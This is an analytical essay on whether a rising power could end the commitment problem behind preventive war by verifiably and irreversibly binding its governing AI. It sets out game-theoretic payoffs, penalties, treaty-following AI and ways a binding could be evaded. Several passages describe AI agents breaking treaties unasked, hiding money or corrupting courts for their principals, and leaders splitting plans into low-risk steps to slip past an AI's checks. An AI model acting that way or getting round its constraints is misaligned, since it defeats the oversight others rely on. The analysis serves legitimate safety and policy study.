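# Can a Rising Power Bind Itself by Irreversibly Rewriting Its Own AI?

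## Why a rising power's promise of restraint is hard to believe

A rising state has reason to promise its rivals that it will not abuse its strength later, but they have reason to doubt it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can lead a declining power to start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. Under one proposed remedy, a state that had come to govern and fight through an AI system would permanently rewrite that system, in a way outsiders could check, so that the AI would keep the promise whatever later leaders wanted. Whether this could help depends on why ordinary promises fail, which the theory of war explains fairly precisely.

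### The puzzle of costly wars

War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this before they start. They could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to a division of land or influence close to the one a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that any explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

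In his example, two players must divide $100. Either can choose to fight instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> respectively, as fractions of the prize. If neither state is risk-seeking, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. This bargaining range is never empty as long as war costs something.

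Fearon finds two explanations for war that hold up, unlike the claims that the two sides wanted incompatible things or that nobody was there to stop them. The first is that states may know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reasons to lie about them. The second is a commitment problem, in which states may agree about everything, including who would probably win, and still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Inspections, hotlines and good spies help with the first problem but not the second, because the declining power may already understand its rival perfectly.

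Preventive war is a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand the most that the declining state would concede rather than fight, and it has no way to commit to demanding less. The declining state can foresee this and, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept", even when it does not expect an invasion. The problem arises even if the rising state is not greedy or hostile, as long as it uses the bargaining power it has.

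### A worked example

Suppose two states share a good, such as a territory, that yields 1 per period, and both value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The winner of a war takes the whole good permanently, but fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, or 1 in total. The declining power would win with probability 0.6 if it fought today, but with probability 0.2 from the next period onward.

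War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining power and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising power. Fighting destroys the remaining 2.

Suppose instead that the declining power does not attack now. After the shift, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it, the same as 0.1 per period. The rising power can therefore limit its offer to 0.1 per period, knowing that the declining power will accept. In the first period, before the shift, the most it can offer is the whole good, worth 1. The declining power would then get 1 now and 0.1 in every later period, worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 altogether. Attacking now is worth 5, so it attacks.

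Yet both powers would prefer some deals. If the declining power could count on a share s in every period, it would get 10s and the rising power would get 10(1 − s). The declining power would get more than 5 if s were above 0.5, and the rising power would get more than 3 if s were below 0.7. Any promised share between 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore leave both better off, provided that the rising power kept its promise.

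| Outcome | Declining power | Rising power |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5 | 3 |
| Peace without a binding promise, at best for the declining power | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| A kept promise of 0.6 per period | 6 | 4 |

The rising power will not keep its promise. In the second period, honoring a promise of 0.6 is worth 4 to it, fighting is worth 7, and dictating new terms, which the other side will accept, is worth 9. The 8.1 in the table is out of reach too, because the declining power attacks first. The rising power therefore ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it might have had, because it is free to break its promise.

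The figure of 1.9 assumes that the rising power can dictate terms after the shift. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a version of the argument without this assumption. The rising power can always secure 7 by fighting later, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less. Even if it gave away everything above 7, the declining power would get 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7) = 3.7, which is still less than 5.

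Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must break down, however skilled the diplomats, when the growth in what the rising side can secure by force exceeds the saving from not fighting. Growth here means tomorrow's amount, discounted to today, minus today's amount. In the example, the growth is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the saving is 2, so the condition holds. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. With the other figures unchanged, the condition holds only if the declining power's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to below about 0.34 in a single period. If it instead falls to the example's low point of 0.2 in two successive drops of 0.2, neither drop meets the condition, and war is possible but not unavoidable.

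In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, perhaps a suspiciously large one, because a state that sees its power declining can usually recover part of the loss by spending more on arms. He leaves open how often real shifts are large enough.

The case of 1914 partly supports this argument. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon says Russia might well have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack. But such a deal, he writes, would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia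 would back down, and their fear of its future strength made them more willing to risk that it would not.

In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment. The United States did not do so. Eisenhower's concern was the cost of permanent deterrence rather than a broken promise, but either concern can lead a state to consider attacking early.

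### Whether AI makes the problem worse

Power usually shifts slowly between states, because economies and armies grow slowly. Powerful AI might be an exception, because it might give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. The paper is about the United States, which Patell and Guest think has some chance of acquiring AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. In the worked example, if the rising power gained such an advantage, its rival's later chance of winning would fall to about zero. The rising power would then have no need to offer the rival anything after the first period, so peace would be worth at most 1 to the rival instead of 1.9. Peace might be worth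 much less than that, since a state with a decisive advantage could threaten its rival's survival as well as its share.

Patell and Guest give two further reasons why promises would suffer. A government's reputation, or a sum of money that it forfeits if it cheats, can hold it to its word today, but these stakes may look trivial beside what a dominant state could take. And intentions change. New leaders come in, or the old ones develop an appetite as dominance comes within reach, so a rival that believes the present government sincere may still doubt the promise. (This is also why they are cautious about costly signals, by which a state tries to prove good faith at some expense to itself.)

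Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the first state to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals should see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack the data centers and chip factories before it is finished. They might use only cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the response would also be limited. A state could race without serious risk of war only if its rivals failed to grasp what was at stake, didn't know about the project because it was kept secret, or thought they might win the race themselves.

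Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this argument is conditional. They assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it because they are responding to people who want to race on the same assumption. They say such an advantage would require a gain in military capability that is extremely rapid or comes in a single leap, and that undermines a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

Opinions on the likelihood of such a war differ widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) at the high end. At the low end they place an article by Burdette and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, on six ways AI could cause the next big war "and why it probably won't". Fearon himself doubts that such a war is likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI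 will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent in a first strike, or a perfect defense against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, vary its routines at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with an overwhelming economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such an opponent.

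Karl Mueller, one of Burdette's co-authors, argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is about to acquire a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if the capability is a fantasy. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state with this fear may feel an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives and, unusually, that faster and more open development might be safer.

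In the worked example, with the other figures unchanged, the declining power attacks as long as its losses from war are below 0.5 per period, or half of everything in dispute. That threshold is high, but a nuclear exchange would exceed it many times over, so the doubters are probably right that a deliberate, all-out preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely. It is harder to rule out a smaller attack, such as sabotage or a cyberattack on data centers, by a government that wrongly expects to keep it small. A believable promise of restraint would therefore have some value to a state that worries about such an attack, even if the decisive advantage never came.

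### The advantage of giving up one's own options

Theorists have long known how a promise could in principle be made believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a class of tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

Schelling says the way to persuade a seller that you will pay no more than a certain price is to "make it true". He gives the example of a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. Saying firmly that he will go no higher is useless. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he does. He would then lose by paying more, and he need only show the seller the contract.

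The buyer binds himself to get more from the other side, whereas a rising power would bind itself to take less, but both gain from being bound. In the worked example, a rising power that can commit to a share of 0.6 gets 4, while one that remains uncommitted gets 3. Fearon notices something similar in his own model, where a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength because this may spare it an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too, in the same way.

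Schelling notes that a commitment is wasted if the other side cannot see it, because the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. He also notes that many commitments are weaker than they look. The seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller would then be bargaining with the third party instead of the buyer. For any supposedly irrevocable promise, one therefore has to ask who could still call it off and what would persuade them to do so.

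States have tried many ways to bind themselves. Ancient enemies exchanged hostages and married their sons to each other's daughters, as Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993). Modern governments stir up public opinion at home to make it hard for themselves to give way, a method he expected to work differently for democratic and totalitarian governments. He also mentions bargaining through an agent whose instructions the other side can see and are difficult or impossible to change. A human agent is useful in a negotiation that lasts some weeks, but over decades he may change his mind or retire, and his employer can replace him.

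The proposal for AI gives this role to a *governing AI*, the system or set of systems through which a state exercises its military and administrative power. While the declining power is still strong enough to attack, the rising power would change the goals, constraints or decision procedure of its governing AI so that the AI would not help destroy or subjugate the other state, or strip it of the share it was promised. The rising power would let the other side verify this change, called a *binding*, and would make it irreversible. Later leaders might want the 0.9 per period that their strength could win them, but the system they would need in order to take it would not help them do so. This works only if orders to the army and the ministries really run through the governing AI, since otherwise a general with a human staff could do what the AI will not. The AI's conduct must also depend on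 something that engineers can rewrite and foreigners can inspect, and the AI must stay in charge, or hand over to a successor with the same binding, for as long as the promise lasts. No state governs itself or commands its forces in this way today.

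## How reliable a binding must be to prevent war

Rewriting a governing AI is a drastic way for a state to make a promise believable. Most milder ways work by ensuring that the state would lose something if it broke the promise. In the appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use a small game-theoretic model to work out which kinds of loss could reassure a rival. They explain why a penalty that would restrain an ordinary state may not restrain one with a decisive strategic advantage, and they give a first estimate of how much doubt a rival can tolerate before it attacks.

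### The signaling game

The game has four steps. Chance first determines whether the rising power is restrained or aggressive, meaning whether it would want to use a decisive advantage against its rival. The rising power knows which it is, while the declining power knows only the odds. The rising power then sends a signal, which lowers its own payoff by m. The declining power sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses c and the game ends. If it waits, the rising power gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

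Peace counts as zero for both sides. If the rising power uses its advantage, the declining power loses V<sub>B</sub>. This is more than the c it would lose in a war, so it would rather fight now than suffer that loss later. An aggressive rising power gains V<sub>D</sub> by using its advantage, and a restrained one gains nothing. Patell and Guest leave these quantities as letters, but numbers make the results easier to follow. Suppose each side loses 2 in a war, the aggressive state's gain is 10, and the declining power's loss when the advantage is used is 20.

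The declining power can be reassured in two ways. In a *separating equilibrium*, restrained and aggressive states choose different signals, so the declining power can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, both choose the same signal, so the declining power learns nothing about which type it faces but may still have good reason to wait.

The kind of cost matters as well as its size. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can send a costly signal. They can tie their hands, by creating a cost they will suffer later if they do not follow through, or sink costs, by paying for something such as a troop mobilization at the outset. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this distinction combines two questions: when the state bears the cost, and whether its later conduct affects that cost. Separating them gives four kinds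 of signal. The last column of the table gives Patell and Guest's results for the basic game.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct on the cost | Does it stop an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | None | No |
| Installment cost | Later | None | No |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if m is at least V<sub>D</sub> |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Yes, if m is at least V<sub>D</sub> |

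### Why an aggressive state copies a sunk cost

Suppose the declining power will attack unless the rising power publicly burns money to prove its good faith. A restrained state would burn at most 2, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would burn up to 12, because it would avoid the same loss of 2 and expects to take another 10 afterwards. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the declining power can't tell from the burning which type it faces.

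Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a dominant state could stop paying them whenever it liked. Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, while the base's construction is a sunk cost. He adds that a state may be able to stop paying some installments, and would then need a further device, such as tied hands, to make the payments believable.

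When a state could win a decisive advantage, an insincere promise to bind itself gives it more to gain from being believed than a sincere one would. In the usual situation, where a state tries to show that it is willing to fight, a state that means its threat generally has more reason to make sacrifices to be believed than one that is bluffing.

Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and paid a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four signals made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, and only the reducible cost did so at 2. But the experiments tested threats rather than promises of restraint, and they measured whether people find costly signals convincing without testing whether they are right to. A rival government might be reassured by a sunk cost when it shouldn't be.

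### Penalties that depend on conduct

With tied hands, the rising power incurs the penalty m only if it uses its advantage. An aggressive state gets V<sub>D</sub> − m from using its advantage and zero from peace, so it refrains only if m is at least V<sub>D</sub>, which is 10 in the numerical example. If m were 8, it would agree to the penalty, wait for its advantage, use it and come out 2 ahead. If m is 10 or more, both kinds of state agree to the penalty, since the declining power would attack one that refused, and both later keep the peace. The declining power never learns which kind it faced and does not need to. A reducible cost, such as a deposit that the state gets back for good behavior, must meet the same condition.

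In this basic game, a state's response to the penalty does not reveal whether it is aggressive, because an aggressive state can always accept the penalty and then do no worse than peace. Patell and Guest find an exception by adding a loss r, which only the aggressive state suffers if it leaves its advantage unused. It might fear, for instance, that its rival will build powerful AI too and overtake it. Such a state refuses the penalty if it prefers fighting at once to both of its other options. Preferring war to accepting and refraining requires r to be at least c, and preferring war to accepting and betraying requires the penalty m to be at least V<sub>D</sub> + c. With the example's numbers, r must be at least 2 and m at least 12.

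The declining power then knows which type of state it faces, but war can still happen. The restrained state accepts the penalty and lives in peace, while the aggressive one refuses and the declining power attacks it. If r is greater than c, no penalty, however large, can get the aggressive state to accept and then hold back, because it prefers war today to holding back later.

### Why growing power shrinks a fixed penalty

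The binding therefore needs a penalty at least as large as the gain from betrayal. The most obvious penalty, a damaged reputation, may be too small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. Foreign governments punish a state that cheats in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state may not need those dealings.

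They suggest strengthening Congress's control over the use of force, so that a president who attacked would defy Congress as well as break a promise. Such a law would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not cover a first strike by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

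In the running example, once power has shifted, the rising power gains 5 by breaking a promise of 0.6 (it gets 9 instead of 4). The penalty would have to be at least that large, which is half the value of everything in dispute. That is also more than the 4 the rising power keeps under the deal, so it would have to put up something else it owns. If powerful AI then made the disputed good ten times as valuable, the gain from breaking the promise would be 50, and a penalty of 5 agreed beforehand would hardly matter. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

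#### Escrow

One response is an escrow arrangement, in which a third party would hold assets belonging to the rising power, which would forfeit them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which a state could leave abroad indefinitely because it could keep using them remotely. It would house many of its chips in a country over which it has little control, and the host could seize or destroy them after a betrayal.

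Alternatively, the third party could return the assets some years after the rising power's AI reached an agreed level. This would give the declining power time to negotiate or catch up.

The deposit still has to be large enough. Since money may matter less in a much richer economy, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But a government tempted by world dominance seems unlikely to give it up to keep its artifacts. Chips are a more plausible deposit, but losing them matters less as the state builds better ones at home.

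A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the declining power, so the attacker would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder, though perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive advantage. As with Schelling's house buyer, the other party to the arrangement might also agree to release the state from it, in this case under threat.

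#### Automatic degradation

Under *automatic degradation*, credible evidence that the rising power had launched a first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of some of that state's most important assets, without any host having to decide. Patell and Guest give the simplified example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centers.

The larger the penalty, the more the state would worry about a rival forging the evidence. An override would protect it against false alarms, but a dominant state could use the same override to escape punishment. It could also build new AI systems that the switch did not control.

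The precedent they cite is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, described how the "snapback" of sanctions worked. Any party to the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief, and the old sanctions returned automatically unless it passed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025. The resolution received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

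In practice, both the trigger and the enforcement were less automatic than this. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts that the United States had already tried to use the mechanism in 2020. The other parties objected that it had lost the right to, and the UN secretary-general declined to proceed. China, Russia and Iran also rejected the European notice in 2025, arguing that the three governments had broken their own commitments. A year after the sanctions returned, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor them, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions remained in force, but the Council had never approved the panel's members.

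A switch in a data center would not rely on other governments to carry out the punishment, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as a first strike and whose evidence to accept.

The Iranian case is also a poor model for restraining a *rising* power. The snapback penalty applied to Iran, the weaker party, while the United States faced no comparable automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018 under a new president. The mechanism also did not prevent an attack, as Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the Europeans gave notice of snapback.

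### Removing the option instead

If the gain from betrayal can outgrow any penalty, the only option left is to make betrayal impossible, or at least very hard. Patell and Guest call a step taken now for this purpose a *foreclosure guarantee*. A state could guarantee that its AI lacks capabilities that would give the state a decisive advantage, such as the ability to design revolutionary weapons or conduct devastating cyberattacks. Or it could guarantee that the AI would not use these capabilities against another state even if its operators ordered it to. Binding a governing AI is a guarantee of the second kind.

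Other guarantees would act on weapons or chips. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to detect an attack reliably even though both sides would have reasons to deceive them, so a simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile inside a certain country's airspace, might be easier to trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that would enforce agreed rules about what anyone may compute on them. No single state could rewrite the rules. A state able to make its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, but only gradually, which would give the others time to react.

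Unlike a penalty, a guarantee of this sort does not have to grow with the value of what the state could take. But when there is more to take, later leaders still have more reason to look for a way around the guarantee, and there may be several. Training may fail to make the AI refuse reliably, or the state may have kept another AI secret. A bound AI might also help build a successor without the binding.

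Patell and Guest add a less obvious way around a binding. Powerful AI would speed up research in general, and people could use some of the resulting technology against the rival without further help from the AI. Preventing this might require forbidding the AI to help with much useful science. A declining power would therefore be unwise to treat any binding as certain.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

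A second part of Patell and Guest's model gives a first answer. It covers the *type shift problem*, their name for the danger that the rising power's intentions change before the advantage arrives. Suppose the rising power changes from restrained to aggressive with probability p. The declining power expects to lose p × V<sub>B</sub> if it waits and c if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most c/V<sub>B</sub>. If it would lose 2 from a war and 20 from a betrayal, it can tolerate a probability of up to 0.1.

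They present this condition as showing how a penalty that would otherwise keep the peace can stop working. But a change of leadership is dangerous only if the new leaders' gain exceeds the penalty m. Otherwise they too will refrain, however aggressive they are, and p does not matter. The condition applies when ambition has raised the leaders' gain above the penalty, or when the penalty was never large enough.

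The same reasoning applies to a binding. If later leaders would certainly use the advantage once they were free to, the failure probability q replaces p, and the declining power waits as long as q is at most c/V<sub>B</sub>. It can tolerate a higher q if it is unsure that the danger will ever arise. For example, if it sees only an even chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, it can accept a q of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic, so they think restraint may be easier to demonstrate than the hardest case suggests. They also note that the declining power may expect to catch up eventually, so a promise may not have to last forever.

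Their game leaves out bargaining, however. The rising power can make up for some of the doubt by promising more, and the running example shows how much. Suppose it promises a share s in every period, and the binding either fails for good after the first period, with probability q, or holds forever. If it holds, the declining power gets 10s. If it fails, the declining power gets s in the first period and then only 0.1 per period, worth s + 0.9 in total. It keeps the peace if

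(1 − q) × 10s + q × (s + 0.9) ≥ 5,

where 5 is the value of attacking now. With a share of 0.6, the left-hand side is 6 − 4.5q, so q can be at most 0.22. With a share of 0.65, it is 6.5 − 4.95q, and q can be at most 0.30.

A binding might instead face a new risk of failure before each later period, as each new government or version of the AI tests it. The last column of the table shows how large that recurring risk can be.

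| Promised share | Rising power's payoff if the binding holds | Highest tolerable q (one chance of failure) | Highest tolerable risk in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 4.2% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 5.6% |

A binding can thus be far from perfect and still prevent a war, but the risk of failure must be much lower if it recurs than if it arises only once. If a 5% chance of failure recurs in every period, even a share of 0.65 is not enough to prevent an attack. A rival would care at least as much about how long the binding would last as about whether it worked at first.

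These limits depend heavily on what each side stands to lose. If failure left the declining power with nothing after the first period, a promise of 0.6 would prevent war only up to a q of 0.19. If failure threatened its survival, and it counted this as a loss of 10 from the second period on, the limit would be 0.07. A more destructive war would raise the limit. If each side lost 0.3 per period from fighting instead of 0.1, attacking now would be worth only 3 to the declining power, and it would tolerate a q of up to 0.56. Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, so an imperfect binding is more likely to be enough between nuclear powers than the table suggests, unless the rival expects to get away with limited sabotage.

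The timing of the concessions matters too. The rising power could hand over the whole good in the first period, while it is still the weaker side, and promise the declining power 0.6 after that. If the binding held, this would be worth 3.6 to the rising power, slightly more than if it conceded a steady share of 0.65. It would also keep the peace up to a q of 0.31, slightly higher than with the steady share, because the first-period concession does not depend on the binding.

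In these calculations, q is the declining power's estimate, which may be much higher than the true figure. A high estimate would not hurt a cynical rising power that shared it and counted on the gains from escaping its binding. At each limit in the table, the chance of escape exactly offsets the larger concessions, so such a government can expect 5 overall, the same as with a perfect binding and a share of 0.5. A government that sincerely believes its binding will hold, and wants it to, gets only the payoff in the second column. If it could persuade its rival to lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.22, it could promise 0.6 instead of 0.65 and keep an extra 0.5, a twentieth of everything in dispute. It should be willing to give up at most that much, in money or exposed secrets, for inspections that would lower the estimate this far.

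## What would be rewritten in the AI

A rising power that wants to lower its rival's estimate of q could give its governing AI rules the AI will not break, or change the AI's goals or how it makes decisions. It could also remove the abilities an attack would require, or put the limits in the weapons instead of the AI.

| What changes | Response to an order to break the promise | Main way it fails |
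|---|---|---|
| Constraints: the AI obeys except where a rule forbids it | It refuses | Leaders find a loophole or a convenient reading of the rule |
| Goals: the AI also values the other state's interests | It refuses if the other state's loss outweighs the gain | The gain outgrows the weight on the other state's interests |
| Decision procedure: the AI keeps promises that it needed others to believe | It refuses, even though betrayal would now pay | The AI decides that its rival never relied on predicting it |
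| Capabilities: the AI lacks a dangerous skill | It cannot do what the leaders ask | General ability makes up for the missing skill |
| Weapons: they fire only in defense | The weapons stay locked | Someone fakes an attack |

### Constraints

Adding constraints changes the AI least, since it still serves its state and only refuses certain orders. The argument for constraints starts from the fact that states and companies can act only through agents. O'Keefe, who helped originate the Law-Following AI proposal, argues that AI agents without legal constraints therefore undermine any agreement people make before advanced AI arrives and hope to rely on afterwards.

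In O'Keefe's example, two leading AI companies consider splitting their future profits so that neither has to sacrifice safety to race the other. But an AI built to enrich one company's shareholders could create a second agent that earned money in secret and sent it to them. The money would never pass through the company, so the other company would struggle to claim its share even if it discovered the scheme. The AI might also corrupt the courts that would hear the claim. Companies that foresaw this would probably not sign. Under Law-Following AI, they would build agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law. They could also let a neutral third party inspect the agents, and agree to settle any ambiguity in the contract in favor of tighter limits on the agents.

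In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply the idea to states, proposing AI agents that would carry out a government's instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. They worry about AI "henchmen", which are loyal to their government but indifferent to law, and might break a treaty unasked because they expected the government to benefit. Foreign governments could not tell whether such a breach had been secretly ordered and might assume it had, so even a sincere government would struggle to prove its good faith. Human officials sometimes balk at an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution, but AI agents may do none of these. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

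They describe one way to build a treaty-following agent, using a model that reasons in writing before it acts. Suppose a treaty guarantees the declining power free passage through a strait, and new leaders order the governing AI to run "safety inspections" that would in practice close it. The AI would take these steps:

1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal and in its own plan for reaching it. Here it notices that the inspections would hold up the declining power's ships.
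2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and works out the plausible readings. "Free passage" might rule out any long delay, or only an outright refusal to let ships through.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of an arbitration body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach, and compares this with a level of acceptable legal risk, which the treaty might define.
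5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it can go ahead.

A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. The agent might therefore rely on a kind of legal intuition in ordinary cases, look up how other agents reasoned about similar ones, or ask a specialist agent for advice.

#### Loopholes and disputed readings

Later leaders could exploit the fourth step. Suppose the AI accepts any action with at most a 5% chance of being a breach. The leaders could divide a plan into 20 steps that each carry a 5% chance. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one breach would be 64%. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge the plan as a whole, but it couldn't if the leaders gave each step to a separate agent with no information about the others. They might also route the forbidden work through a department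 whose agents the treaty did not cover. A state could close this last loophole by making all its agents treaty-following. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention the loophole, but they analyze only the narrower case in which not all agents are treaty-following.

Leaders may not need a loophole if they can dispute what the words mean. Patell and Guest give American examples from arguments over the president's power to use force. Government lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and that strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The government partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping to defend another country, and Patell and Guest point out that a dominant state could justify crushing a rival in the same way. An AI that learned law from the same government might accept such arguments.

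Developers often train models on human ratings, which can push a model toward answers users want to hear. A treaty-following agent with this tendency might offer strained readings of the treaty that suit its leaders, and its written reasoning might not reveal this. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests by the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis, in which language models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers.

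Lack of legal skill is probably a smaller problem. AI-written pleadings, submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025, earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. Better models should improve on this, but they would also be better at finding loopholes for a client. Much would depend on whether training had led the AI to try to comply with the treaty or only to produce a respectable argument that it had complied.

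O'Keefe's rule that ambiguity should mean tighter limits would rule out many convenient readings of the treaty. It would also make the AI refuse some things the treaty was never meant to forbid, perhaps including legitimate defense. An independent arbitration body could decide hard cases more sensibly, as long as a dominant state could not intimidate it. Neither measure would help if the leaders could release the AI from the treaty by withdrawing from it.

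#### Sovereignty in model specifications

A state could also add constraints without a treaty. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the United Nations Charter, and developers could train models to act on that pledge. A modest precedent is Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI marketed as trained on material including the norms of international humanitarian law.

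Such a clause would signal good intentions even if officials could get around it fairly easily. The government could strengthen it by making changes to the specification public, restricting access to models that lacked the clause, and having auditors watch for its removal. In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would always respect sovereignty, so the state could not use any of them to destroy or subjugate a rival. But a specification only describes how the developer wants the AI to behave, and training may not produce that behavior.

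Sovereignty clearly rules out conquest, but it may not protect the 0.6 per period that the declining power receives in the running example. A dominant state might take most of a disputed trade or resource through economic pressure while leaving its rival formally independent. If the share consisted of payments, an AI that only refused to attack would not deliver them. It would have to be bound to make the payments, and Maas and Olasunkanmi do envisage treaties that compel their agents as well as restrain them, for example to share the benefits of AI. A government would give up much more control to an AI that paid foreigners against its orders than to one that only declined to attack them.

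### Goals

A constrained AI may still want whatever its leaders want, and look for permitted ways to get it. The rising power could instead make the AI value the declining power's interests for their own sake. In the signaling game, an aggressive rising power gained 10 by using its advantage, while the declining power lost 20. An AI that gave equal weight to both would compare:

Use the advantage: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

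Keep the peace: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

The AI would keep the peace whatever the rising power's leaders ordered, as long as it gave the declining power's interests more than a third of the total weight. The leaders would have no treaty text to reinterpret. But if the gain grew to 100 and the loss stayed at 20, the weight would have to exceed five sixths. A fixed weight can therefore become too small as the gain grows, just as a fixed penalty can.

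A more thorough version would combine the two sides' AI systems. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, imagined two AIs building a third to maximize a weighted average of their *utility functions*, the numerical scores they give to possible outcomes. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to verify the new AI only once, as they built it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Alternatively, each AI could modify itself to pursue the combined goal, if a trusted third party could verify and enforce the agreement.

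For two states, a full merger would mean that neither had its own army. The rising power's leaders could not order the merged AI to break the promise, because they would no longer command it. This would solve the commitment problem because the two states would no longer be separate parties, but few governments would accept that just to avoid a war they might think unlikely.

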